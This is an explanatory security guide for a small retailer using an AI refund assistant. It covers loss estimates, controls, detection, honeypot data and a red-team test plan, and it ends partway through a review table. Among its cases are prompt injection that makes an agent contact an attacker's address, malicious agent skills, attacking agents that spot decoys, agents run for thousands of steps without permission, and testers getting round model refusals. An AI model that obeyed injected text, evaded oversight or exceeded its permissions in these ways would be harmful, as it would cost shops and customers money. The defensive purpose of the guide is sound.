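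The defender must then rely mainly on noticing the attacker during those 190 tries. With a 5% chance of detection on each try, only one attacker in about 17,000 would get through unnoticed. If 400 attackers kept trying until they succeeded or got caught, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 2%. With only three defences, which may be closer to what a small shop has, an attacker needs about 57 tries and has a 5% chance of staying unnoticed, so at least one of the 400 would almost certainly succeed. These estimates assume that the defender repairs everything after catching someone, so a shop that merely blocks the account would do worse.

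### One failure that affects every account

The retailer's expected loss is €60,000 a year whether the 10,000 attempts succeed or fail independently or all together, but the worst case is very different. If they are independent, about 20 will succeed in a typical year, and rarely more than 30. If they all use the same method against the same defence, there is a 0.2% chance that all of them succeed, and otherwise none do. At €3,000 each, 10,000 successes would cost €30 million, which could ruin the shop.

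Real attacks fall in between, so the retailer should estimate shared failures separately. Suppose someone finds a way to get a €50 refund on any account, and the method spreads before the retailer can stop it. With 200,000 accounts, the loss could reach €10 million. If the chance of this is 1% a year, it adds €100,000 to the expected yearly loss, which is more than the expected loss from all the ordinary attacks together.

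Limiting each incident to €500 wouldn't help, because no single refund is above €50. The shop's own records wouldn't give much warning either. If the chance of such a failure is 1% a year, five years of records will contain none about 95% of the time, and an estimate from those records alone would then put the risk at zero. The retailer has to look for shared failures in the system's design, by asking which single key, flaw or supplier could affect every account at once.

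## Choosing controls that stop cheap attacks

A control is any measure that prevents an attack or limits its damage. The attacker in the retailer's threat model runs ready-made tools, perhaps through an AI agent, and spends an hour or two on this shop. A control only has to make the standard method fail, because this attacker will usually move on to another shop.

The controls below follow the course of an attack. The retailer hides its private systems from scans, protects its logins, installs fixes quickly, limits what an intruder or a misled assistant can do, and checks what its suppliers send.

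### Taking private systems off the internet

Scanners find a machine because it answers them. If a firewall accepts connections only from listed machines, a stranger's probe gets no reply, and the stranger can't guess passwords or try to exploit flaws. The retailer's model server needs to answer only the program that runs the shop's website, and the refund interface only the assistant. Administrators can reach their page through a VPN. The model server should also require a key, because otherwise one wrong network setting will open it to everyone.

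*Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes minimising internet exposure as one of the most effective ways to reduce the number of exploits aimed at an organisation. It gives priority to administrators' login pages and old systems. The agency gives no measurement of the effect, but the mechanism is hard to dispute, and the FortiGate attacker recorded closed ports as one of the obstacles.

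The work might take a day, and staff working from home have to connect to the VPN first. The VPN faces the internet, so it needs security updates and strong logins too. This control usually fails when someone makes an exception. An engineer might open a port to fix a fault and forget to close it, or a colleague might start a test copy of the assistant on another server with no firewall. Moving a service to an unusual port is a poor substitute, because it only stops attackers who check only the usual ones.

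### Protecting logins

The chat window, the support inbox and the customer login page have to stay public. For logins, the best evidence that a control can affect mass and targeted attackers differently is several years old. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined what happened in early 2018 when Google asked for extra proof of identity during suspicious sign-ins. The data covered 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers targeting 214 specific account holders.

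| Extra proof | Bots blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9 points) |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6 points) |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Naming the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% (±26 points) |
| Naming the last sign-in location | 100% (±28 points) | 10% | Too few cases |

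Targeted attackers got past text-message codes 24% of the time, compared with 4% for bulk phishers. A bot with a list of stolen passwords can't get the codes because it doesn't have the owners' phones. A phisher can relay a code that the victim enters on a fake login page, and a targeted attacker has time to try several tricks on the same person. Sign-in prompts did better than text messages, probably because a prompt shows the device and location of whoever is signing in, while a text message contains only a number.

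Targeted attacks on an account were also expensive. In *New research*, Google's summary of the work, Thomas and Moscicki (2019) describe criminals who charged around $750 to break into a single account and sometimes kept trying for more than a month. At that price, an attack to get a €50 refund would lose money. Thomas and Moscicki estimate that one user in a million faces this level of risk.

Doerfler and colleagues counted an attack as blocked whenever the attacker didn't pass the challenge, even if the attacker never tried. Some bots only check whether a password works, so the 100% block rate may overstate how well the control works. The block rates for targeted attacks are per challenge, and successful targeted attacks involved up to nine challenges. If three attempts each had an independent 24% chance of success, 56% of attackers would get in.

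The figures for text-message codes are probably also too high for bulk phishing in 2026, because criminals now rent kits that relay codes automatically. Passkeys, which are secret keys stored on a phone, computer or small hardware device, deal with this problem. The browser will use a passkey only at the genuine site's address, so a victim can't hand it over to a fake page.

The hardware security keys in Google's data rely on the same check. They blocked every phishing attempt in the sample, but the sample was so small that the margin of error was 28 percentage points. Thomas and Moscicki add that no one who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. The case for passkeys is therefore based more on how they work than on attack counts. techUK reports that the UK's NCSC now promotes passkeys as a safer and simpler alternative to passwords.

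Attackers can bypass passkeys through account recovery. If an employee who loses a phone can get back in by answering an easy question, so can an attacker. Google's system asked for the strongest proof the owner could be expected to give, and didn't offer an easier test to anyone who failed. A passkey also doesn't help once malware on an employee's laptop has stolen a logged-in session.

The main drawback is delay for honest users. In one Google experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when challenged. But over 97% of users got into their accounts soon after seeing a challenge, about the same as with a password alone. The retailer can require passkeys for its few administrators and send customers an emailed code only when a sign-in looks unusual or someone changes where a refund goes. The emailed code is weaker than a passkey because some thieves will also have the customer's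 email password.

### Installing fixes before exploitation spreads

CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon's 2026 report found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. Organisations partly fixed another 58% and left the other 16% unfixed, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The data came from security companies including Qualys, which supplied more than a billion anonymised records (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

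The 43-day median and the 26% share of flaws fully fixed may measure different things, since CyberScoop quotes Verizon as measuring the median "by detection". The median probably covers only the cases where the fix was completed. If organisations had fixed half of all listed flaws within 43 days, the share fully fixed would exceed 26%.

Suppose mass exploitation starts five days after a fix appears. An organisation that takes 43 days to apply the fix is exposed for 38 days. Of the flaws that eventually get a full fix, about 92% are still open on day five, assuming each open flaw has the same chance of being fixed on any given day. Including the 74% of listed flaws that never get a full fix, about 98% of all listed flaws are at least partly open when the attacks begin. The true exposure is lower if organisations with partial fixes protected their internet-facing machines first.

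The next table shows how many days a system stays exposed under different patching routines, counting from the day the fix is released. Cyber Essentials, the UK government's certification scheme for basic security, allows 14 days to patch serious flaws.

| When the retailer installs the fix | Attacks start on day 5 | Attacks start on day 1 | Attacks start 7 days before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
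| Day 43 | 38 | 42 | 50 |
| Day 14 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| Weekly updates, on average | 0.3 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| Daily automatic updates, on average | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

If someone tries the exploit on the shop's server about once a week, at least one attempt is almost certain during 38 days of exposure. Weekly updates reduce the chance to about 4%. Daily updates are better than weekly ones only if exploitation starts before day five, which it may. ENISA warns that attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that an update fixes, and it cites industry research in which attackers weaponised new flaws within 15 minutes of disclosure.

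The last column reflects an estimate in Google's *M-Trends 2026* that exploitation begins, on average, seven days before a fix exists. Atkinson concludes in *Security Stagflation* that telling people to patch faster is no longer a strategy. But most exploitation could still come after the fix. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the fix and one flaw 115 days before it, the average is the same. Low-skill attackers mostly strike after someone has published an exploit, so fast updates should still stop many of them. Against the rest, the retailer has to rely on its firewall and on limiting the damage they can do.

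Automatic updates sometimes break things. ENISA expects that providers of critical services may have to accept this risk because human approval takes too long, and that small organisations will find the change harder. For a small shop, losing an occasional afternoon to a bad update is probably less harmful than a break-in. More commonly, automatic updates miss some software. The operating system's automatic updates often don't include a model server or framework that someone installed by hand, and old software may no longer get fixes.

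### Whether AI or slow patching explains the rise

In Verizon's 2026 report, exploiting software flaws was for the first time the most common way attackers got in. CPO Magazine reports that Verizon's researchers blame difficulty keeping up with patching more than AI. The data ends in October 2025, so the stronger models of 2026 can't have contributed. Verizon also moved some cases from stolen logins to a new category, pretexting (deceiving someone with an invented story), but exploitation would have ranked first without that change.

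Organisations had more flaws to patch, so slow patching is only part of the explanation. According to CyberScoop, the typical organisation had 11 listed flaws to deal with a year earlier. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that this number rose by nearly 50%, which would make it about 16. Fixing 38% of 11 flaws or 26% of 16 both come to about four fixes. The calculation is rough, since it combines a median with an overall percentage, but it suggests that organisations fixed about as many flaws as before from a longer list.

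AI may have helped to lengthen the list, and the evidence for this is stronger in 2026. Atkinson cites a forecast by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, of about 66,000 newly published flaws this year. Volume was running 46% above FIRST's February forecast, and FIRST named AI-assisted discovery as one of three causes. One company told ENISA that it had published about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day.

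FIRST calculates that only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 are likely enough to be exploited to need urgent attention, and that the amount of patching needed has stayed nearly flat. Atkinson accepts the figure but thinks the hard part now is identifying that 7%. Tenable, which sells software for doing that, expects AI to make the problem much worse.

The longer list and the slow response to it look like the better explanation for the year to October 2025. AI's share of the 2026 break-ins is still unknown. The age of the exploited flaws would help to estimate it, because attackers don't need a fast AI model to use a flaw that has had a fix available for six months. More attacks within hours of disclosure would suggest that AI played a part.

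The answer affects how much protection the retailer can expect from updates. A shop that updates every day is largely out of the at-risk group if slow patching is the main cause, but even daily updates will sometimes come too late if AI cuts the warning to minutes. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that in late October 2026, governments and companies were working on urgent updates for two critical flaws in a programming language vital to 70% of websites. People had found the flaws with AI assistance, and an attacker could in theory have used them to control a web server without a password.

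### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The assistant should be able to request a refund but not issue one. An ordinary program outside the model can look up the order, check that it qualifies and hasn't already been refunded, and send the money only to the card used for the purchase. The program never reads the customer's message, so the message's wording can't affect its checks. Asking the model to confirm its own decision would be a much weaker control, because the attacker's text would still be in its input.

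Some claims, such as a customer's statement that a vase arrived broken, can't be checked against the shop's records. The shop should require an employee's approval for these claims when they exceed a certain amount, or when one customer makes several. If the threshold is too low, the employee will face a hundred requests a day and start approving them without looking.

A daily limit on total refunds caps the loss from a trick that works on every account. If the limit is €1,000 a day and the attack takes two days to notice, the loss is €2,000 instead of up to €10 million. An attacker could still use up the limit every morning and delay honest customers' refunds, which would be annoying but tolerable. The limit will also be too low after Christmas, and whoever raises it must remember to lower it again.

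The payment company should enforce this limit, because a thief who copies the payment key can bypass the retailer's own program. If the payment company offers these restrictions, the key should allow only refunds to the original card and work only from the retailer's server. The mail key should open the support inbox but not the owner's correspondence. If the retailer switches to a commercial model, its key needs a monthly spending cap so that someone who resells stolen access can't run up an unlimited bill.

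The assistant's access to data needs similar limits. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations that use AI to search for software flaws to give it only the permissions it needs and run it in its own account, in a sandbox isolated from other systems. The same advice suits a refund assistant. When a customer is logged in, the surrounding program should add that customer's number to every request for an order, so the model cannot look up anyone else's. An email is much weaker evidence of who sent it, so the assistant should reveal order details only after the customer logs in.

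The retailer can also restrict which outside addresses its server may contact, such as those of the payment company, the mail provider and the sources of its updates. This makes it harder for an intruder to send data out or download tools. CPO Magazine quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck on Log4Shell, a flaw buried in a lot of software. He says that organisations that filtered outgoing traffic gained time to find their vulnerable copies. This is one specialist's recollection, and there is no measurement of these limits as good as Google's login data. The case for them rests mostly on arithmetic, and they lose their value if the program that enforces them has a bug.

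### Checking what suppliers send

A firewall doesn't help when the attack arrives in a routine update. The retailer can "pin" its packages, which means installing only a named version whose digital fingerprint matches a recorded one. If an attacker later takes over a package and publishes a malicious version, the retailer's systems won't install it until the retailer chooses to update.

The retailer should keep its own copy of the agent skill, read the instructions and scripts, and remove anything that fetches further instructions from outside. Limits on outgoing traffic help if this review misses something. Air Security's test attack would have failed on a server that couldn't open the researchers' web page.

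Reviewers can miss a few hostile lines in a long script, and a small shop may have nobody who would recognise them. An AI model can help with the reading, though the hostile text may mislead it too. If the skill only looks up parcel locations, writing a little code to replace it might be less work for the shop than reviewing every new version.

Pinning conflicts with fast patching because a pinned package doesn't receive fixes. The retailer could let the operating system update automatically but wait a week before accepting new versions of small packages and skills, which gives other people time to discover a malicious one. It should skip the wait when a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Some attacks will still get through, via either malicious updates or unpatched flaws, but delaying every fix by a week would lose most of the benefit of daily updates.

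### What Cyber Essentials shows about basic controls

Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access control and malware protection. At the basic level, firms assess themselves. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor tests a sample of the firm's systems, and the certificate lasts a year, according to DSIT, the UK's technology ministry.

The NCSC says that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without a certificate, a figure that comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification. DSIT's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* says instead that certified organisations make 92% fewer claims. That would mean little if it referred to total claims, because so few firms hold a certificate.

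Even the better version compares different kinds of firm. Suppose 1% of uncertified firms and 0.08% of certified firms make a claim each year, a difference of 92%. If only 0.2% of firms careful enough to seek a certificate would have made a claim without one, certification reduced their claims by 60%, which would still be a large effect for such simple measures.

The NCSC also reports that security incidents fell by around 80% after a company required certification throughout its large supply chain. The incidents might have fallen for other reasons, and a success story on the scheme's own website is unlikely to be typical. Unlike Google's data, neither figure separates mass attacks from targeted ones.

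Few firms take part in Cyber Essentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* reports 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, compared with about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses, or roughly 1%. techUK reports that in November the government announced a £2.4 million fund to take 75% off the price of a new certificate for small and medium-sized firms. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC regards the scheme as a starting point. The retailer would need more than the scheme's five controls, because none of them governs when an AI assistant may pay out a refund.

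### Whether attackers just move to weaker victims

One objection to basic security is that it protects the organisations that have it by diverting attackers to those that don't. The FortiGate attacker moved on to easier victims, and techUK reports that the NCSC expects organisations with old technology and few resources to become more attractive targets. Neither source measures how many attacks are diverted this way.

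Whether better defences shift attacks onto other victims depends on what limits the attacker. Someone who tries stolen passwords on every account already reaches the weak ones, so if 50 of 500 victims fix their passwords, 450 remain and no one new is harmed in their place. But an attacker who needs days inside each network, and has access to 600 networks but time for only 50, will still rob 50 if 100 of the owners improve their defences. Basic controls therefore prevent harm in the automated stages of an attack, but mostly shift it to other victims in the stages that take labour.

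Secure defaults set by suppliers avoid much of this problem because they protect careless owners too. The million-target attack in the earlier example made a profit of $43,000 on costs of $7,000. That profit barely changes if only the most careful 1% of targets improve their security. If a manufacturer's new default protects 90% of the would-be victims, the attacker takes in $5,000 and loses $2,000 overall. A criminal who expects a loss won't launch the attack, so the remaining 10% are safer as well.

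Secure defaults have limits. Ollama blocks outside requests by default, yet thousands of owners have opened their servers to the internet. A better default would require a password when the owner opens the server to other machines. Devices with older, weaker defaults also stay in use for years. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell connected products with secure default settings, but most of its duties start only in December 2027, and it largely exempts noncommercial free software.

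### What standards and laws require

Most available standards are voluntary for a shop like this one. RAND's 2024 report on model theft defines five security levels, one for each level of attacker it describes. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has a security baseline for AI systems called EN 304 223. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets security duties for AI systems the law classes as high-risk.

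| Source | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's two lowest security levels | Enough security to stop most OC1 and OC2 attempts to steal a model's parameters | Voluntary | Limited, because anyone can download this model's parameters |
| ETSI's baseline | 13 principles from design to disposal, including secure infrastructure, suppliers and updates | Voluntary European standard | A useful checklist for the AI parts |
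| Article 15 of the AI Act | Resistance to attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including poisoned data and misleading inputs | Law, but the duties don't apply yet | Probably none, since refund assistants aren't on the high-risk list |
| NCSC New Zealand | Less internet exposure, fast updates, supplier checks and minimal permissions for AI | Voluntary advice | Close to the controls above |

Article 55 of the AI Act already requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. ENISA notes that this duty has existed since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. The duty might make commercial models less useful to attackers, but it doesn't secure the retailer's server.

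### The retailer's controls by loss avoided per euro

The retailer expects to lose €60,000 a year to ordinary attacks and €100,000 to the small chance of a refund trick that works on every account. To rank the controls, it has to divide the €60,000 between attack routes. The following amounts, like the costs, are invented: €12,000 for exposed systems, €12,000 for unpatched software, €7,500 each for staff and customer logins, €9,000 for ordinary refund tricks, €6,000 for suppliers and €6,000 for everything else.

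| Control | Yearly cost | Loss avoided | Avoided per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund checks outside the model, narrow keys and a daily limit | €2,000 | Nearly all of the €100,000 and two-thirds of the ordinary refund tricks: about €106,000 | €53 |
| Firewall around private systems | €300 | 90% of the loss from exposed systems: €10,800 | €36 |
| Passkeys for staff | €300 | 90% of the loss from staff logins: €6,750 | €23 |
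| Daily automatic updates | €1,000 | 80% of the loss from unpatched software: €9,600 | €10 |
| Pinned packages and a reviewed skill | €1,500 | 60% of the loss from suppliers: €3,600 | €2.40 |
| Emailed codes for unusual customer sign-ins | €3,000 | 80% of the loss from customer logins: €6,000 | €2 |

The refund controls' first-place ranking depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of a trick that works on every account. If the chance is 0.1%, they avoid €8 of losses per euro spent and drop to fourth. The firewall and the passkeys take about a day each, so the retailer may as well set them up while someone writes the refund program.

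The savings also overlap, so they can't be added together. Once refunds go only to the card that paid, a thief has less reason to break into a customer's account, so the emailed codes prevent less loss. If that halves the codes' €6,000 saving, they only just cover their cost.

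## Detecting attacks, testing the defences and revising the threat model

Some attacks will get past the retailer's controls, for instance by exploiting a flaw before a fix exists. The damage depends partly on how soon somebody notices. The assumptions behind the controls also go out of date, so the retailer has to test those assumptions and decide when to revise them.

### Why lists of bad addresses and files miss so much

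Security companies publish indicators of compromise, which are internet addresses, file names and other traces of earlier attacks. A defender can load such a list into a firewall and block everything on it, but this works badly against people who use common tools from rented servers. AWS listed only two addresses for the whole FortiGate campaign. It warned that lists have limited effect in this case because professional security testers use the same open-source programs, so finding one of these programs on a network doesn't prove an attack.

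Decoy servers, or honeypots, which imitate a real service and record whoever connects, give some idea of how much an address list misses. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated the model server Ollama, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university. Of the 2,793 addresses that contacted them, about 65% contacted only one decoy and 8% contacted all four. If four organisations had each run one of these decoys and shared their lists, about two-thirds of the addresses would have been no use to the other three.

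Blocklists work better against the sources that send the most traffic. GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, and both already had long records of attacks. Blocking those two would have removed most of the traffic but would not have stopped another campaign in the same data, which came from 62 addresses in 27 countries.

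In that campaign, 99% of the attacks had the same fingerprint, a pattern in how a program writes its web requests. A fingerprint can identify a tool even when its user changes address, but it can't show what the user wants. GreyNoise thinks these users were probably security researchers or people looking for flaws to report for a reward.

Lists of bad files have similar gaps. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who installed cryptocurrency miners on the company's decoys. These programs use the victim's computer to earn money. One attacker deleted the installation folder while the miner kept running in memory, which left little on the disk to find. Another put the miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder.

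A free blocklist is still worth using because it keeps the logs readable. But the retailer shouldn't judge it by the share of requests it blocks, since two noisy machines can account for most of them.

### Behaviour to watch instead

Attackers can change their IP address in seconds, but they still have to take the actions that achieve their goal. Wiz recommends watching for an AI server that starts a shell, a program for giving commands to the operating system. The retailer's model server rarely needs to do this, and the alarm works whether the attacker used a software flaw, a stolen password or a planted instruction.

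| Behaviour | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model server starts a shell | Exploited flaw or malicious skill | A maintenance script |
| A refund has no customer conversation behind it | Stolen payment key, or a refund tool open to strangers | An employee made the refund by hand |
| The server tries to contact an unapproved address | Theft of data, or a download of the attacker's tools | A supplier moved its service |
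| Use of the model jumps at four in the morning | Strangers running their own work on it | A sale, or customers abroad |
| Many accounts share a device, a card or nearly the same wording | One person behind all of them | A family, or a complaint template from a consumer website |

Unusual spending is often the only sign that strangers are using a model, because they may leave the owner's data alone. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that one group ran five AI agents through a decoy after using up its paid credit elsewhere. In another case, someone used a decoy to run an automated hacking agent against a French online shop, and told the agent to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. The retailer pays a fixed price for its server, so its bill might not change, and it should count requests and processor time instead.

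### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the shop has a million customer sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. That gives 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so under 2% of the alarms are real. At five minutes each, checking all the alarms would take an employee about 425 hours.

Catching more attacks would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 2% of alarms would be real, because honest sessions outnumber malicious ones by 10,000 to one. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest session in 10,500.

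The same detector is much more useful when attacks are common. If 10,000 of the million sessions were malicious, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. So when a working refund trick is spreading, the retailer should take seriously the alarms it would normally leave until last.

Combining evidence from several accounts also helps. Suppose five people are behind the 100 malicious sessions, with 20 accounts each, and the shop can group sessions that share a device or a card. For simplicity, assume that the honest sessions also fall into groups of 20. If the shop raises an alarm only when at least five sessions in a group look suspicious, all five malicious groups would almost certainly trigger it. If false flags were independent, about one honest group in 22 million would trigger it, and the shop has only about 50,000 groups.

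Linked sessions aren't independent, because whatever links them can also make them all look odd at once. Students on one university network might all order on the same evening, or one phone update might change how a whole group's sessions look. If this affects one honest group in 1,000, there will be 50 false alarms alongside the five real ones. About 9% of alarms are then real, but an employee can check 55 groups far more easily than 5,095 sessions.

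Attackers' sessions are linked too. Someone who has learned to make one session look normal will probably do the same in all 20, so the detector may miss all of them instead of 5%.

Before adding a second signal, the retailer should measure it on sessions that the first signal has flagged. A new device might appear in only 1% of honest sessions overall but in 40% of those that the first signal flags. Requiring both signals would then remove 60% of the false alarms, rather than the 99% expected from the overall rate.

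The retailer can also reduce the harm from false alarms by choosing a milder response. Holding a €50 refund for a day is a minor annoyance to an honest customer, so it's reasonable even if only 9% of alarms are real. Closing the customer's account needs much better evidence.

### What decoy servers have recorded

Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because no honest customer has a reason to use one. The retailer could store an invented employee's login on its server and raise an alarm whenever anyone tries it. The login wouldn't open anything, and an attempt to use it would probably mean that someone had looked through the server's files.

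Most visitors to the decoys run by security companies and universities are compiling lists of targets. The two noisy addresses that GreyNoise recorded spent eleven days from 28 December 2025 checking for more than 73 models, mostly with harmless messages such as "hi". Zenity Labs, a security company's research arm, recorded about 60,000 similar checks from 235 addresses between February and June 2026. One visitor tried 31 models while working through 40 possible keys, including a well-known default.

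Elzer and colleagues ran decoys that received 290,887 requests between 29 June and 20 September 2026. Most were attempts to identify the server and the models it offered, but some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners, inject prompts or use an agent's tools. A single address sent 63,690 requests, about 22% of the total, while a typical address sent two or three.

The totals don't show whether attacks are increasing, because each team used different decoys and GreyNoise counted sessions while the others counted requests. GreyNoise, Wiz and Zenity sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. The university researchers have less reason to do so, and they too found mostly automated searching and some real attacks.

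Decoys are more useful for showing how quickly attackers act. LiteLLM is a program that passes requests to several companies' models and holds the keys for them. A serious flaw in it became public on 10 April 2026. Zenity saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw within five days, and nearly 600 requests from eight addresses over six weeks.

Wiz also recorded a form of prompt injection in which the attacker doesn't need to see the agent's reply. The injected text tells the agent to run a command that contacts an address the attacker controls, and the contact shows the attacker that the agent obeyed. Wiz didn't capture the text, but inferred its wording from activity on the decoys. If the retailer limits outgoing connections, it can block the contact, and the blocked attempt is a good reason for an alarm.

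Decoy records may become less representative as attackers learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind AI-run attacks, cites an attacking agent that correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt included clues and 19% of the time when it didn't. If more agents do this, decoys will mostly record careless attackers. Defenders have also tried using hidden instructions to make attacking agents reveal themselves or sabotage their own work, but developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

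### What model providers and agencies do

An AI company can see preparations for an attack that the victim can't. Anthropic bans accounts, such as the 832 in its study, and now also blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive. Guru and colleagues give ransomware development and large-scale data theft as examples. A verification programme lets security professionals continue to make requests that are useful to both attackers and defenders.

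Dangerous accounts can be hard to identify by counting the techniques they use. The attacker behind a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. This attacker had built software that let Claude Code carry out one stage of the attack after another by itself. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous actions.

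A provider also has the base-rate problem, since many honest programmers ask about software flaws. Its blocks don't affect open-weight models, and a banned attacker could use somebody else's server, much as the group whose credit ran out turned to one of Zenity's decoys.

Agencies can warn victims directly, as the NCSC does through its free Early Warning service. According to techUK, enrolment rose by 52% in the latest annual review, and the service sent more than 50 million events in twelve months. HSToday gives 13,178 organisations and 316,343 alerts for the previous review. Events and alerts are probably different units, so the 150-fold difference between the totals doesn't measure growth in attacks.

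If the 52% applies to that earlier figure, about 20,000 organisations now each receive an average of 2,500 events a year, or seven a day. The 8,500 organisations with suspected compromises are far too few for most of these events to be separate break-ins. A small British shop should still join, because an outside warning may be the only one it gets. In its May newsletter, DSIT (2026) describes a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge that commits companies to signing up.

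### A test limited to the attacker's means

Companies often hire experts to try to break into their systems. Experts would probably find a flaw in the retailer's systems, but that wouldn't show whether a novice could have found it. To test its threat model, the retailer should give the testers only what it assumes the attacker has.

The testers get an ordinary customer account, tools that anyone can download, one commercial model and the strongest open-weight model they can rent, but no inside information. Each tester has two hours to work, after which an agent may continue unattended for a day on a budget of $50, roughly the cost of one full run with GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated network. The testers can tell the agent to try again but can't write or repair code themselves. If the commercial model refuses a request, they have to get around the refusal as an attacker would.

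People without security experience make the best testers, because even an expert who follows the rules will recognise which of the agent's ideas are promising. Someone experienced should still supervise in case the agent does something dangerous.

The testers should attack a copy of the system that uses dummy payments and invented customers. The copy may lack the real server's flaws, such as a port left open by mistake, so the testers should also scan the real server without trying to break in. The hosting company has to agree to the scan first. The retailer's staff should know which month the test is in but not which day, so that the retailer can measure how long they take to notice the attack.

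Testers can also fail because the test was too weak. The retailer can check for this by putting a default password or an outdated framework on a second copy. If the testers don't find that either, their failure on the main copy is little evidence that its defences work.

A pass means that these tools and models, within this budget, didn't break into this version of the system. The result doesn't cover experts, employees with passwords or next month's exploits, and it doesn't prove that few novices would succeed. If ten independent testers all fail, the retailer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of similar attackers would get in, which could still be about 100 of the 400 attackers in its loss estimate. Sixty failed agent runs, costing about $3,000, would lower that limit to about 5% if the runs were independent, but runs of the same model often fail at the same point.

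The testers should record what stopped each failed attack. A closed port will stop the next attacker too, but an agent that ran out of money halfway through a promising attack might have succeeded with $100.

A failed test is easier to interpret, because it identifies a route that a novice can use. The retailer should close that route and repeat the test with different testers. According to techUK, the NCSC planned to launch a scheme by the end of 2026 to vouch for companies that simulate attacks. The scheme might help a retailer find a competent supervisor, but the retailer would still have to set the limits.

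### Signs that the threat model no longer fits

An attacker who uses simple methods may still be working for a government. Hostile states were behind about three-quarters of recent cyberattacks on British infrastructure, according to the NCSC's chief executive in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Using an open-weight model doesn't prove that someone is an amateur either, since ITPro reports that Russian hackers adapt and retrain such models for intelligence work. The retailer should suspect more than an amateur if an intruder keeps returning after the usual methods fail, ignores money they could steal, or looks up particular customers, such as soldiers who have parcels delivered to a base. An amateur with a grudge might do some of this too, but in either case the retailer can no longer assume that the attacker will give up.

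A skilled intruder may be hidden among thousands of clumsy attempts. If the retailer sorts its alarms by number of requests, a careful person who sent three will rank far below the machine that sent 63,690. The retailer should look first at attempts that worked, such as a login that succeeded on the first try from a new device, and at what happened next. Detailed knowledge of the system is another sign of skill, although a novice's tool may supply it. Some attackers on Wiz's decoys extracted LiteLLM's main key from the program's memory, but Wiz notes that the tool's designer could have been the one who knew how.

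A newly published exploit can break the assumption that novices don't have attacks for which there is no fix. This happened in October 2026 with two critical flaws in the programming language PHP. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that a working attack tool appeared online, with a video guide, before the fix. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy network also caught attempts to exploit the flaws before they were public, and that the company didn't know how those attackers had learned of them.

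The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The number later reached millions, its chief executive said in ITPro's *‘I've not seen anything like this in a long, long time’*. Most of these attempts may have failed, but a shop whose daily update ran an hour before the fix came out would have been exposed for another 23 hours. The NCSC advised organisations that couldn't fix the flaws immediately to consider taking their systems offline, so someone at the retailer needs the authority to close the shop at short notice.

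Published tests should reveal a stronger open-weight model before the retailer's logs do. The sign in the logs would be an attacker who repeatedly fails, makes a sensible change and tries again within seconds. A stronger commercial model could produce the same pattern, but the retailer needs to revise its assumption about novices in either case.

AI agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and a scale of human skill does not describe such attackers.

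The retailer can also invalidate its threat model by giving the assistant a new tool. If the assistant could change delivery addresses, for example, a thief could redirect a €900 camera, and the €50 limit on refunds wouldn't prevent it. Strangers may discover the tool quickly, as some visitors to Zenity's decoys tested what an agent could do. A tool, key or permission in the retailer's records that wasn't there at the last review is a sign that the threat model needs revising.

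### Review dates for the retailer

The first review covers the retailer's assumption about what AI can do for a novice, because that assumption is based on tests from July 2026 and expired in November. The other review dates assume that the retailer adopts the threat model in December 2026. Each review needs a named employee to carry it out, because otherwise everyone may assume someone else is doing it.

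| Date or event | What to review | Action |
|---|---|---|
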